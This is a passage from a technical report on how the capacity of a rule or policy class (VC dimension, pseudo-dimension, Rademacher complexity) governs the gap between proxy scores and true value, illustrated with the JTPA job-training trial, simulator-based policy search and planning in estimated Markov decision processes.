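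Adding \$10,000 to everyone's earnings changes nothing of substance, but it can change which rule wins, because in a finite sample the weights for a given rule don't average exactly one. An analyst could therefore influence the result just by recoding the outcome, a problem that doesn't arise with ordinary classifiers. Subtracting the average outcome from everyone's before choosing a rule fixes this.

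### How fast the regret shrinks

The working-paper version, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, sets out four assumptions. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment in the data must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Outcomes must lie within a range of width $M$. Everyone must have had a probability of at least $\kappa$ of getting each treatment. And the class of rules must have a finite VC dimension $v$. The analysis also takes the trial's participants to be a random sample of the people to whom the rule will apply. Then, whatever the distribution of outcomes,

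$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(f^*) - V(\hat f)\,] \;\le\; C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant and $f^*$ is the best rule in the class. The proof starts from the same limit on regret as before, twice the largest error in the class.

No method can improve on this rate for every population. For any way of turning trial data into a rule, there is some population for which the expected regret is at least about $0.03\,M\sqrt{v/n}$, provided $n$ is at least $16v$. To see why, suppose that everyone falls into one of $v$ types, that the rules can treat any combination of types, and that training either helps or harms each type by a small amount $\gamma$. The trial has about $n/v$ people of each type, so the noise in each type's estimated effect is of order $\sqrt{v/n}$. If $\gamma$ is about that size, any method will often get the sign wrong, and each mistake lowers the average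 outcome for that type by $\gamma$.

A rule that offers training to everyone below some level of education has VC dimension 1. A linear rule in ten variables has VC dimension 11. With 11,204 people, $\sqrt{v/n}$ is 0.0094 for the threshold rule and 0.031 for the linear rule, which is 3.3 times as large. Reducing the linear rule's value to 0.0094 would take about 123,000 people.

In dollars, the theorem is much less informative. If outcomes ranged from zero to \$100,000 and two-thirds of people got an offer, the lower bound would be \$28 per person for the threshold and \$93 for the linear rule. The upper bounds would be about \$2,800 and \$9,400, each multiplied by $C$. Capacity gives the rate at which worst-case regret falls but leaves a wide range for the size of the regret.

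Mistakes are rarer than in the worst case if the class contains the best of all possible rules and few people have a treatment effect near zero. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that the rate then improves to $(v/n)^{(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means fewer people near zero. When nobody is near zero, this approaches $v/n$. But the economist Jörg Stoye shows that if the agency may use any rule at all and some characteristic is continuous, the worst-case regret doesn't shrink however large the trial is. The best rule could then be too intricate for any finite sample to reveal.

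Many datasets don't come from trials, so the analyst has to estimate the treatment probabilities. Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee then converges only as fast as that estimate, which is usually slower than $1/\sqrt n$ for flexible methods. Athey and Wager (2021), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, instead use a "doubly robust" score. It starts with a prediction of how much each person would gain from treatment, then adds a weighted correction for how far their actual outcome was from the outcome predicted for them. The models behind each person's score are fitted on other people's data.

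This helps because the errors of the outcome model and the probability model roughly multiply, so two errors of 0.1 contribute an error of about 0.01. According to the review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), this restores the $\sqrt{v/n}$ rate, up to constants and logarithmic terms. The framework also covers some cases where people chose treatment for unrecorded reasons, as long as other features of the data still identify the treatment's effect.

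### The job-training trial

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied their method to data from a large experiment under the US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). The experiment offered a randomly chosen two-thirds of applicants a mix of training and job-search help, and tracked applicants' earnings for 30 months. The 2017 working paper uses 11,204 adults. The published version uses 9,223, as *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) notes. The dollar figures below are from the working paper.

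The rules could use only years of education and earnings in the previous year. Rules in the quadrant class set a cutoff on each variable, in either direction, and offer training to people who pass both. Rules in the linear class offer training to people for whom a weighted sum of the two variables is above a cutoff. For comparison, the working paper also reports two methods that predict each person's benefit, one with linear regression and the other with a flexible kernel regression, and offer training wherever the prediction is positive. Gains are averages per member of the population, relative to training no one. The last column shows gains after subtracting the program's average cost of \$774 per person offered training, with the rules chosen again to include that cost.

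| Rule | VC dimension of class | Share offered training | Estimated gain | Gain net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | 0 | 100% | \$1,157 | \$385 |
| Best quadrant rule | 3 | 93% | \$1,277 | \$687 |
| Best linear rule | 3 | 90% | \$1,408 | \$712 |
| Linear regression | 3 | 100% | \$1,157 | \$466 |
| Kernel regression | much larger | 82% | \$1,867 | \$1,257 |

The estimated gain is larger for richer classes, but the best score in a class can't fall when the class grows, so some of the increase would appear even if education and earnings had nothing to do with who benefits. The 95 percent intervals are wide, from \$519 to \$2,034 for the quadrant rule and from \$592 to \$2,225 for the linear rule, and both contain the \$1,157 from training everyone. After costs, both intervals also include zero.

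Kitagawa and Tetenov gave no interval for the kernel rule. Chen, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment*, worked out how to compute one for the unrestricted best rule and obtained similar estimates from the JTPA data.

The choice of data and estimator can matter as much as the choice of class. *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (2024) estimates a gain of about \$1,440 from training everyone with at most 15 years of education. That rule belongs to both the quadrant and the linear class, so its estimated gain in the working paper's analysis can't have exceeded \$1,277. The two estimates for this rule therefore differ by at least \$163, more than the \$131 difference between the two classes. The 2024 paper also finds that training had no statistically significant effect in eleven of the twelve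 education groups, so variation between the estimates isn't surprising.

### How much of the winner's gain is real

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, measured the overstatement in simulations based on the 11,204 JTPA participants. They compared 13 threshold rules (VC dimension 1), which train everyone with at most a given number of years of education, with 91 interval rules (VC dimension 2), which train everyone whose years of education fall between a lower and an upper limit. In each of 10,000 simulated datasets, they picked the rule with the highest estimated gain and compared that estimate with the rule's true gain.

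When no rule had any true effect, the winning rule's estimated gain was too high 89 percent of the time for thresholds and almost always for intervals, with median overstatements of 0.82 and 1.3 standard errors. When the true gains were set equal to the estimates from the real trial, the winning rule's estimate was too high 60 percent of the time for thresholds and 65 percent for intervals, with median overstatements of 0.25 and 0.35 standard errors. The working paper's confidence interval for training everyone implies a standard error of about \$330, so the overstatement in this more realistic case is roughly \$80 for thresholds and \$115 for intervals, a modest part of a gain above \$1,000. The overstatement disappeared when one rule was far better than all the others.

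The number of rules is a poor guide to the overstatement because many of the rules are nearly identical. With no true effects, the median overstatement was 0.82 standard errors for the thirteen thresholds, which is what the best of three independent options would give. For the ninety-one intervals it was 1.3, which corresponds to about seven independent options. The square root of the VC dimension predicts that the overstatement should be 1.41 times as large for intervals as for thresholds. In the simulations, it was 1.6 times as large with no true effects and 1.4 times as large with the realistic ones. Two classes are too few to establish a law, but capacity correctly predicts the direction and approximate size of the change.

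An agency can get an unbiased estimate by choosing the rule on half the data and evaluating it on the other half, but it then tends to choose a worse rule. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in a later version of *Inference on Winners*, simulated this for the JOBSTART experiment, which tested training programs for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Picking the best site from half the data rather than all of it lowered the true effect at the chosen site by \$514 on average, or about 26 percent. They also offer corrections that use all the data. In the JTPA simulations, the corrected estimates were almost free of bias but typically somewhat further from the truth than the uncorrected ones.

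### Where capacity works, and what would break it

VC dimension does well, though not perfectly, on the four tests from the start. It is easy to calculate for the rules an agency would plausibly adopt, which usually have to be simple enough to explain to applicants. It also tracks the change in overstatement between the two simulated classes, but it doesn't reflect whether one rule is clearly better than the others.

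Capacity does not distinguish between search methods. Linear regression and empirical welfare maximization both choose a rule from the linear class, but in the JTPA data regression gave past earnings a positive weight and welfare maximization gave them a negative one. The limit on the proxy gap applies to both methods, but the limit on regret applies only to the rule with the highest score. If the true effects aren't linear, the regression's rule can remain worse than the best linear rule even with unlimited data. For small problems like this one, standard optimization software can find the highest-scoring rule exactly, so the choice of search method need not matter much.

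Capacity also doesn't show whether the outcome measure is wrong. Including the \$774 cost of training lowers the share of people the best quadrant rule assigns to training from 93 percent to 83 percent, but it doesn't change the class or its VC dimension. If earnings leave out part of what the agency cares about, a larger trial will only help it find the best rule for earnings more reliably.

The good results depend on three features of the setting. One is that the agency makes a single decision per person, so each person is one complete test of a rule. If it decided every month, only people whose whole sequence of treatments matched the rule would count, and each person's weight would be the product of their monthly weights.

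Every kind of person in the trial must also have some chance of each action. With two-thirds offered training, the smaller of the two probabilities, $\kappa$, is one-third. If some group had only a 1 percent chance of an offer, $M/\kappa$ would be 33 times as large, and a few people with weights of 100 could determine which rule is chosen. If nobody in that group were offered training, the data would contain no evidence about how training affects them. Outside a trial, caseworkers may steer the most motivated applicants into training. If nobody records motivation, the scores will include its effects in the estimated benefit of training, and more data won't correct the error.

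Finally, the rule must not change who arrives or what training does for them. Kitagawa and Tetenov warn that their estimates fail if applicants can misreport their education or earnings to qualify. Tetenov also mentions effects on other people. For example, if a rule trains thousands of workers for the same local jobs, each may gain less than the trial's participants did. If only the mix of applicants changes, and training still has the same effect on people with the same characteristics, the agency can reweight the trial data to match the new population. The $\sqrt{v/n}$ rate then still holds, with a larger constant.

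JOBSTART shows how large a failure of this kind can be. Its San Jose site raised earnings in the third and fourth years by more than \$6,500 per person, and the US Department of Labor then tried that site's approach at 12 new sites. The estimated effect there was −\$1,135. Andrews and colleagues corrected San Jose's estimate for its having been picked as the best of 13 sites, but San Jose was so far ahead of the others that the correction changed the estimate by at most \$3. They conclude that the program's true effect differed between San Jose and the new sites, perhaps because of San Jose's close ties with local employers. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the number of sites in the original search.

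## Choosing a strategy by its results in a simulator

An elevator controller makes thousands of decisions a day, and each one affects who is still waiting at the next. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, use this example to introduce the general problem of how much simulation it takes to pick a strategy that is close to the best in a given class. In the example, the simulator generates random riders and tracks how long they wait. A strategy is a policy that chooses each action from everything observed so far, such as which call buttons people have pressed.

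The true value $V(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward, and its proxy score $U(\pi)$ is its average total over the simulated runs. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times as much, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Distant rewards then hardly matter, so a run can stop at a horizon of $H$ steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 1, stopping after 51 steps changes the total by less than 0.05. The results below assume that the simulator is exactly right, so the proxy gap comes only from the limited number of runs.

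### Why simulated runs are hard to reuse

A labeled example tests every classifier at once, because we can check what each would have answered. The sample needed to choose among $N$ classifiers therefore grows only with $\log N$. A simulated run is less useful because, if two strategies disagree at the third step, the rest of the first strategy's run may describe situations that the second would never reach. The obvious method is to simulate each strategy separately, but then the number of runs grows in proportion to $N$. Going from a thousand strategies to a million takes a thousand times as much simulation, although $\log N$ only doubles.

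The job-training trial avoided this problem by assigning treatment at random and scoring each rule on the people whose treatment agreed with it. The same method works here in principle. With two possible actions at each step, a run of random actions agrees with a given strategy at every step with probability $1/2^H$, or about one in a million for 20 steps. Kearns and colleagues prove that such runs are enough to evaluate a whole class of strategies, even if the engineer can never restart the simulator from the middle of a run, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the horizon.

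### Trajectory trees

The main method uses a simulator that can start from any state. The engineer simulates both actions from the starting state and records the new state, observation and reward for each. Repeating this from each new state down to depth $H$ produces a binary tree whose branches cover every possible sequence of actions.

A deterministic strategy follows a single path through this tree. Starting at the root, the path follows the branch for whichever action the strategy takes given the observations so far. The strategy's score on the tree is the sum of the discounted rewards along this path. The path is equivalent to an ordinary simulated run, so the score is right on average. The same tree also contains a run of every other strategy, so the number of trees needed for $N$ strategies grows only with $\log N$.

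For infinite classes, VC dimension takes the place of $\log N$. With two actions, a deterministic strategy is a yes/no rule whose inputs are histories of observations, so a class of strategies has a VC dimension $d$ like any other class of such rules. The question is how many different lists of scores the class can produce on $m$ trees. If two strategies get different lists, they must have different scores on at least one tree, so they must choose different actions at some node of it. Every new list of scores therefore requires a new pattern of yes/no answers on the nodes. There are fewer than $m\,2^H$ nodes at which a strategy has to choose, and a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $k$ points in at most $(ek/d)^d$ ways once $k$ is at least $d$. The number of different lists is therefore at most

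$$\left(\frac{e\,m\,2^H}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 10 and the engineer builds 1,000 trees. For a single decision, without the factor $2^H$, the limit would be about $2^{81}$ lists. With 20 decisions in a row it is about $2^{281}$. That is a huge increase, but still far below the $2^{1000}$ lists it would take to sort the trees into high and low scores in every possible way. What matters for uniform convergence is the logarithm of the count, and the horizon adds only $dH$ bits to it. The number of trees that brings every score within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is of order

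$$\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(Hd+\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. Nothing in this formula depends on how many states the world has or how complicated it is.

A tree for 20 decisions takes about 2.1 million calls to the simulator, so 1,000 trees take about 2.1 billion. A single tree for 51 decisions would take about 4.5 quadrillion. The total number of calls therefore grows linearly with the VC dimension but exponentially with the horizon. An engineer who improves one strategy step by step can build only the branches that the current strategy uses, so each step of the search takes far fewer calls. The guarantee still covers the whole class because it applies to the full trees, including any branches that were never built.

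### Fixing the random numbers in advance

In *PEGASUS* (2013, first presented in 2000), Ng and Jordan avoid building the trees by removing the simulator's random number generator and supplying the numbers themselves. The next state is then a fixed function of the current state, the action and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. If an action succeeds with probability 0.8, for example, the simulator can count it as a success whenever $p$ is at most 0.8.

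A "scenario" is a starting state and a list of random numbers, one for each of the $H$ steps. The engineer draws $m$ scenarios once and tests every policy on them. In an elevator simulator, this could mean that every controller serves the same riders arriving at the same times. Since a scenario determines what would happen under any sequence of actions, it can replace a whole trajectory tree while storing only $H$ random numbers. The engineer still has to run each new policy through the scenarios, which takes $mH$ simulated steps. Kearns and colleagues noted when they announced the method that the guarantee limits the number of scenarios, not the total number of calls to the simulator.

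Reusing the random numbers also keeps near-copies from widening the gap. A million almost identical controllers would have independent errors if the engineer tested each one on fresh random riders, but on the same riders they all get almost the same score.

With two actions, the counting argument for trees applies unchanged. However complicated the world is, the number of scenarios needed is polynomial in the VC dimension of the policies and in $1/(1-\gamma)$, which sets the scale of the horizon. The same is essentially true for any finite number of actions.

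With infinitely many actions, this guarantee fails even for the simplest policies. Ng and Jordan consider policies that always take the same action. In their example, a coin toss pays $+1$ or $-1$, and the action doesn't affect the odds, so every policy is worth 0. But the simulator converts random numbers into results differently for each action. Each action has its own losing set, the random numbers that lead to $-1$. This set is made of finitely many intervals with rational endpoints and has total length one half, and every set of this kind belongs to some action. Whatever random numbers the engineer has drawn, some action's losing set contains none of them. The policy that always takes that action wins in every scenario, so it scores 1 although it is worth 0.

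All the policies are equally good, so there is no regret, but the gap never shrinks. It would shrink if the programmer rewrote the simulator to return $-1$ for every action when $p$ is at most one half. This would simplify the relation between a policy and its result in a given scenario without changing the world or the policies.

For infinite action sets, Ng and Jordan therefore put their conditions on the policy and the simulator combined. Under a fixed policy, the next state is a function of the current state and the random number. Their theorem requires each coordinate of this function to come from a class with pseudo-dimension at most $d$. It also requires that two states a distance $x$ apart be at most $Bx$ apart after one step under the same policy and random number, for some fixed $B$, and that the reward change gradually in the same sense. Over a run, a difference between states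 can then grow by a factor of at most $B^H$. The number of scenarios depends on $B$ only through its logarithm and stays polynomial in $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The method did well in two experiments. In the first, an agent had to cross a five-by-five grid, seeing only whether there were walls next to it, and 20 percent of its moves went in a random direction. There were 65,536 possible policies, few enough to test all of them. Ng and Jordan found good policies with surprisingly few scenarios, and performance approached the best possible as the number of scenarios grew. They then scrambled the random numbers differently for each state and action, which left the odds of each outcome unchanged but made the simulator more complicated. As they had predicted, the chosen policies got slightly worse.

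In the second experiment, Ng and Jordan searched for a policy that could ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometer away. The policy had 30 adjustable weights, and they used only 30 scenarios of 500 steps each. In 500 test rides with ten separately trained policies, the longest route was about 1.07 kilometers, compared with about 7 kilometers for policies in earlier work with the same simulator. A bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ would be useless with as many weights as scenarios. The bicycle also falls over once it tilts past 12 degrees, an abrupt change that the smoothness condition rules out. Ng and Jordan point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

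### A simple policy with complicated results

Some such condition is necessary, though. In *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* (2006), Bartlett and Tewari constructed two policy classes that are simple by the standard measures but that nobody can search reliably by simulation.

In their world, the state is a number between $-1$ and $1$, and the reward at each step is the state itself. An action can move the state up or down by any amount within those limits, so a policy can be described by a function $f$ from the current state to the next. Only the starting state is random.

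Each policy in the first class has a finite list $T$ of special points between 0 and 1. If the current state is negative, the policy moves it to $-1$. If it is exactly 0, the policy leaves it there. From a positive state $x$, the policy moves to

$$f_T(x)=\max_{y\in T}\,\max(w-|x-y|,\,0)\;-\;w,\qquad w=\frac{\varepsilon}{|T|},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed number and $|T|$ is the number of points in the list. The graph of this function for positive $x$ is a flat line just below zero with a narrow spike at each point of $T$, and the tip of each spike just touches zero. So a state on the list moves to exactly 0, and any other positive state moves to slightly below 0.

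At the next step this tiny difference becomes a large one. A state of exactly 0 stays there for good, while a state slightly below 0 drops to $-1$ and stays there. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the list is 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, then $w$ is 0.025 and the runs look like this:

| Starting state | On the list? | State after one step | State from step two on | Discounted reward from step two on ($\gamma=0.9$) |
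|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.61 | No | −0.010 | −1 | −8.1 |
| 0.50 | No | −0.025 | −1 | −8.1 |

The figure of 8.1 is $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, the total weight of all the rewards from the second step onward.

Now suppose the starting state is equally likely to be any of a million points, and the person choosing the policy doesn't know which points they are. The best policy lists all of them and loses nothing from step two on. After 1,000 simulations, the chooser has seen at most 1,000 of the points. A policy that lists those points gets a perfect score in the simulations, but on new runs it ends up at $-1$ at least 99.9 percent of the time. Guessing more points doesn't help, because there are infinitely many numbers to guess from. With a million simulations, the same thing would happen if there were a billion starting points. Bartlett and Tewari prove that for any number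 of simulations and any method of choosing, some distribution of starting states leaves an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}-2\varepsilon.$$

This is the memorizer from the start of the report in the form of a policy, and again the gap can be large while the regret is small. If the starting state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a finite list covers only a negligible share of the possible states. All the policies are then about equally bad, so there is almost no regret, but the memorizing policy's score is still 8.1 too high.

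Testing single steps would not reveal a problem. After one step from a positive state, the results of any two policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The class also has a finite fat-shattering dimension, which guarantees uniform convergence for the one-step rewards. This dimension is a version of pseudo-dimension that ignores differences smaller than a chosen margin. The functions meet the smoothness condition with $B=1$ everywhere except at 0, where the jump to $-1$ occurs.

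The spike functions have infinite ordinary pseudo-dimension, which would have been a warning. Pseudo-dimension counts differences of any size, and $f_T(x)$ reaches 0 exactly when $x$ is on the list, so the spike functions can split any set of positive points in every possible way. Bartlett and Tewari's second class has pseudo-dimension 1, so this warning is absent there.

The second construction stores the list in the digits of a number. There are as many finite lists of points as there are irrational numbers between 0 and $\varepsilon$, so every list can have its own code number. From a positive state $x$, the policy interleaves the binary digits of $x$ with those of the list's code, puts a minus sign in front and moves to the result. At the next step it separates the digits to recover $x$ and the list, then moves to 1 if $x$ is on the list and to 0 if not, and stays there.

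All the policies in this class use the same decoding rule. Their first moves differ only in the code, and changing the code shifts the whole graph up or down by a constant. A family of parallel curves can't sort even two points in every possible way, so the pseudo-dimension is 1. Yet after two steps the policies can sort any finite set of starting points in every possible way, and the worst-case expected regret is again at least $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ minus a small constant.

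This example is more contrived than the first, as Bartlett and Tewari say, and it depends on numbers with infinitely many digits. If the code had only 64 binary digits, there would be at most $2^{64}$ policies, and the bound for finite classes would apply. The spikes also need unlimited precision, but they cause trouble in a more familiar way, by letting a difference too small to matter at one step decide which side of a threshold the state falls on at the next.

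### Limiting the computation

Bartlett and Tewari also give a condition under which simulation does work, and it doesn't require smoothness. Suppose that $d$ real numbers specify each policy, and that computing the action, the next state or the reward takes at most $\tau$ operations each. An operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or comparison of two numbers. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the expected regret is at most about $3\varepsilon$ once the number of simulated runs is of order

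$$\frac{R^2\,H\,d\,\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

The proof treats a whole run as one calculation that takes the policy's parameters, the starting state and the random numbers, and outputs the total reward after at most $6\tau H$ operations. An earlier theorem by Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum limits how many patterns a calculation of a given length can produce as its parameters vary, so the total reward, as a function of the scenario, has pseudo-dimension at most $4d(6\tau H+3)$. The proof then uses the usual uniform convergence argument.

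Both counterexamples violate the condition. The spike policies need one parameter for each point on the list, and the list can be arbitrarily long. The digit policies have a single parameter, but no fixed number of arithmetic operations can separate infinitely many digits. The condition also excludes the one-parameter family of sine waves, which has infinite VC dimension, because computing a sine is not a permitted operation.

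The theorem gives a safe number of runs, but that number is a poor estimate of how many are needed. For a problem about the size of the bicycle ride, with 30 parameters, 500 steps and, say, 100 operations for each calculation, the upper bound on the pseudo-dimension is about 36 million. The guarantee would require far more than 36 million scenarios, but Ng and Jordan did well with 30 scenarios.

### Measuring the capacity of the results

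In a problem with many steps, the capacity that matters is that of the set of functions from scenarios to total rewards, with one function for each policy. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies Rademacher complexity to this set, using each policy's total rewards in the scenarios as its scores. The winner's expected gap is again at most twice this complexity.

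This measure gives the right answer for the spike policies with $\gamma = 0.9$. Rademacher complexity is at most $\varepsilon/2$ when applied to the state after one step, but it is 4.05 when applied to the rewards from the second step on, because a suitable list can give a reward of 0 in every scenario with a plus sign and $-8.1$ in every scenario with a minus sign. Twice 4.05 is 8.1, which is exactly the gap of the memorizing policy when the starting state can be any number between 0 and 1.

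With only two actions, the capacity of the policies is still a reasonable guide. Kearns and colleagues show that the dimension of the total rewards is then at most of order $Hd$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the policies. At each step, a policy can affect what happens only through one yes/no choice. A real-valued action has no such limit, and the digit policies use such an action to pass an entire list from one step to the next.

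Programs that write text one token at a time show the same difference. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study rules that repeatedly add a symbol to the end of a string, with the last symbol as the answer. If the symbols are 0 and 1 and the one-step rules have VC dimension $d$, the answers after $T$ steps have VC dimension at most of order $Td$, and some classes reach $Td$ exactly. In the construction that reaches it, a rule gives its answer only when the string ends with the right password, which the rule writes during the earlier steps. If the symbols can be any real number, the one-step rules can have finite pseudo-dimension while the answers have infinite pseudo-dimension, as with Bartlett and Tewari's policies.

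Between these extremes, the capacity of the one-step rules doesn't determine how fast the capacity of the answers grows. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) show that for 0/1 symbols, practically any rate between no growth and growth in proportion to $T$ occurs for some class. They also prove that no single dimension of the one-step class can both identify the classes whose answer capacity grows more slowly than $T$ and bound that growth.

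If the training examples include all the intermediate symbols, and some rule in the class produced them, the amount of data needed no longer depends on $T$. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reduces it to the amount needed to learn a single step, up to a constant factor. This task differs from searching for the highest total reward, because the learner is copying a process that it can watch step by step.

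The number of parameters doesn't settle the question either. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (Xie, Ma and Xin, 2024) considers a shop that chooses a rule for reordering stock by testing it on $N$ past records of demand, each covering $T$ periods. Demand doesn't depend on what the shop orders, so every rule can be tested on the same records. One class of rules sets a separate target stock level for each period, so it has about $T$ parameters. Rules in another class have only two parameters, $s$ and $S$, and order enough to bring stock up to $S$ whenever it falls below $s$.

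When costs are averaged over the periods and there is no fixed charge for placing an order, the largest expected gap in the first class is of order $\sqrt{1/N}$ and doesn't grow with $T$, even though that class has a target for each period. For the two-parameter class, the gap can grow almost as fast as $\sqrt{\log T/N}$. The classes differ because a slight change in one period's target changes the stock and the costs only slightly, while a slight change in $s$ can decide whether the shop orders today or next week, which can shift the timing of every later order. The growth is slow, since going from 10 periods to 1,000 raises $\sqrt{\log T}$ by a factor of only 1.7.

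## Planning ahead in a model estimated from data

The elevator simulator was exactly right, but planners often have to estimate their model from experience, which leaves it wrong in places. Suppose a firm decides each week whether to service a machine or keep it running. It doesn't know how fast the machine wears out, so it estimates the odds from its maintenance records and looks for the schedule that would earn the most if those estimates were correct. The proxy is what a schedule earns in the estimated model, and the true value is what it would earn on the real machine.

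Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set $S$ of states (the machine is new, worn or broken), a set $A$ of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a policy needs to name just one action for each state. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

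With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a planner looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Planners often use a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the true value, to save computing time. With a perfect model, a smaller discount factor can only make the policy worse. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that with an estimated model it can make the policy better, even when computing time is unlimited. Their explanation is that the planning horizon controls the capacity of the class of policies the planner chooses from.

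### Which policies could the planner choose?

Suppose the planner knows the rewards and must estimate only the transition probabilities. Let $\Pi_\gamma$ be the set of policies that are optimal, at discount factor $\gamma$, for at least one set of transition probabilities. Whatever the data, the planner will choose a policy from $\Pi_\gamma$, so $\Pi_\gamma$ is its option class.

Jiang and colleagues' first theorem describes how this class grows as $\gamma$ increases. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward matters, so the data have no influence and the class contains a single policy (unless two actions tie). Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the class. Once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the class has at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, unless the best available reward is the same in every state.

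No policy drops out when the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because a policy that is optimal in some world at 0.5 is also optimal at 0.9 in a slower version of that world. In the slower version, the state stays the same with probability 8/9 at every step. Everything takes longer, but the higher discount factor exactly compensates for the delay. The value of every policy is five times what it was, so the ranking stays the same and the same policy is optimal. The same construction works for any two discount factors, with a different probability of staying in the same state.

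The lower limit comes from a world with a heaven, the state with the highest reward, and a hell, a state whose best reward is lower. In each of the other $|S|-2$ states, one action leads to heaven forever and every other action leads to hell forever. A sufficiently patient planner will choose the action that leads to heaven, whatever the immediate rewards. Any action can be given this role in each state, so every combination of actions across these states is optimal in some world. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are therefore optimal in some world.

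### A bound with two parts

The second theorem turns the size of the class into a limit on regret. Suppose the planner has seen $n$ outcomes of each action in each state, rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount factor that defines the true value. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret from any starting state is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}\;+\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

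The first part bounds the loss from looking less far ahead, which would occur even with a perfect model. It equals $R_{\max}$ times the difference between the evaluation horizon, $1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$, and the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead.

The second part limits the loss from errors in the model. Its proof is the same as for a finite class, counting each combination of a state, an action and a policy as one option. The horizon enters twice, because an error about where an action leads can throw off the estimate of future reward by up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the planner can repeat such an error at every step. This part grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data, so the bound as a whole tends to be smallest at an intermediate horizon, which lengthens as data accumulate.

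Here is the bound for 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1, a true discount factor of 0.99, 20 samples of each action in each state, and $\delta=0.05$:

| Planning discount | Short-horizon part | Model-error part, counting one policy | Model-error part, counting all 1,024 | Total, counting one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 101.3 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81.8 | 116.7 | 171.8 |
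| 0.99 | 0 | 8,176 | 11,669 | 8,176 |

Discounted rewards in this world can't add up to more than 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. At a planning discount of 0.9, the bound is about 172 even with only one policy in the class, so it gives no information about the size of the loss.

A third theorem uses Rademacher complexity instead of a count of policies. For each policy, Jiang and colleagues take the function that adds the observed reward to the discounted value of the next state, and they measure the complexity of the whole set of these functions on the samples. This version also applies when the planner estimates the rewards too. It isn't tighter in the example with a discount of 0.9, where the terms other than complexity already add up to about 348.

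Jiang and colleagues measured the Rademacher complexity in 10,000 random worlds and found that it rose steadily with the discount factor. They left a proof that it grows with the planning horizon for later work. Some of the rise may have little to do with variety among the policies, because longer horizons make all the values larger, and multiplying every score in a class by ten also multiplies the class's Rademacher complexity by ten.

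### Random worlds and a rover

To test the predictions, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to any of five next states, and the true discount factor was 0.99. For each world they produced 1,000 datasets of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs), with 10 random actions per run. The smallest datasets had an average of 2.5 observations of each action in each state, and the largest had 25. The planner computed the exact optimal policy in the estimated model for planning discounts from 0 to 0.99.

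Regret fell and then rose as the planning discount increased. In the plotted world, it was lowest at a discount well below 0.99, and more data lowered the curve and moved its lowest point toward longer planning horizons. Across all 1,000 worlds, the best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and within almost every individual world.

A related test shows the Goodhart effect directly. Jiang and colleagues scored the chosen policies twice, in the estimated model and in the real world, using the true discount factor both times. As the planning discount factor rose, the score in the model kept improving, while the real-world score improved at first and then got worse.

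These effects go in the direction the bound predicts, but their sizes are very different. In the plotted world, the regret averaged over starting states stayed below 5, where the worst possible loss is 100. The bound is also a poor guide to choosing a horizon. With 20 samples it is lowest at $\gamma = 0$, but in the experiments looking a few steps ahead worked better even with far less data.

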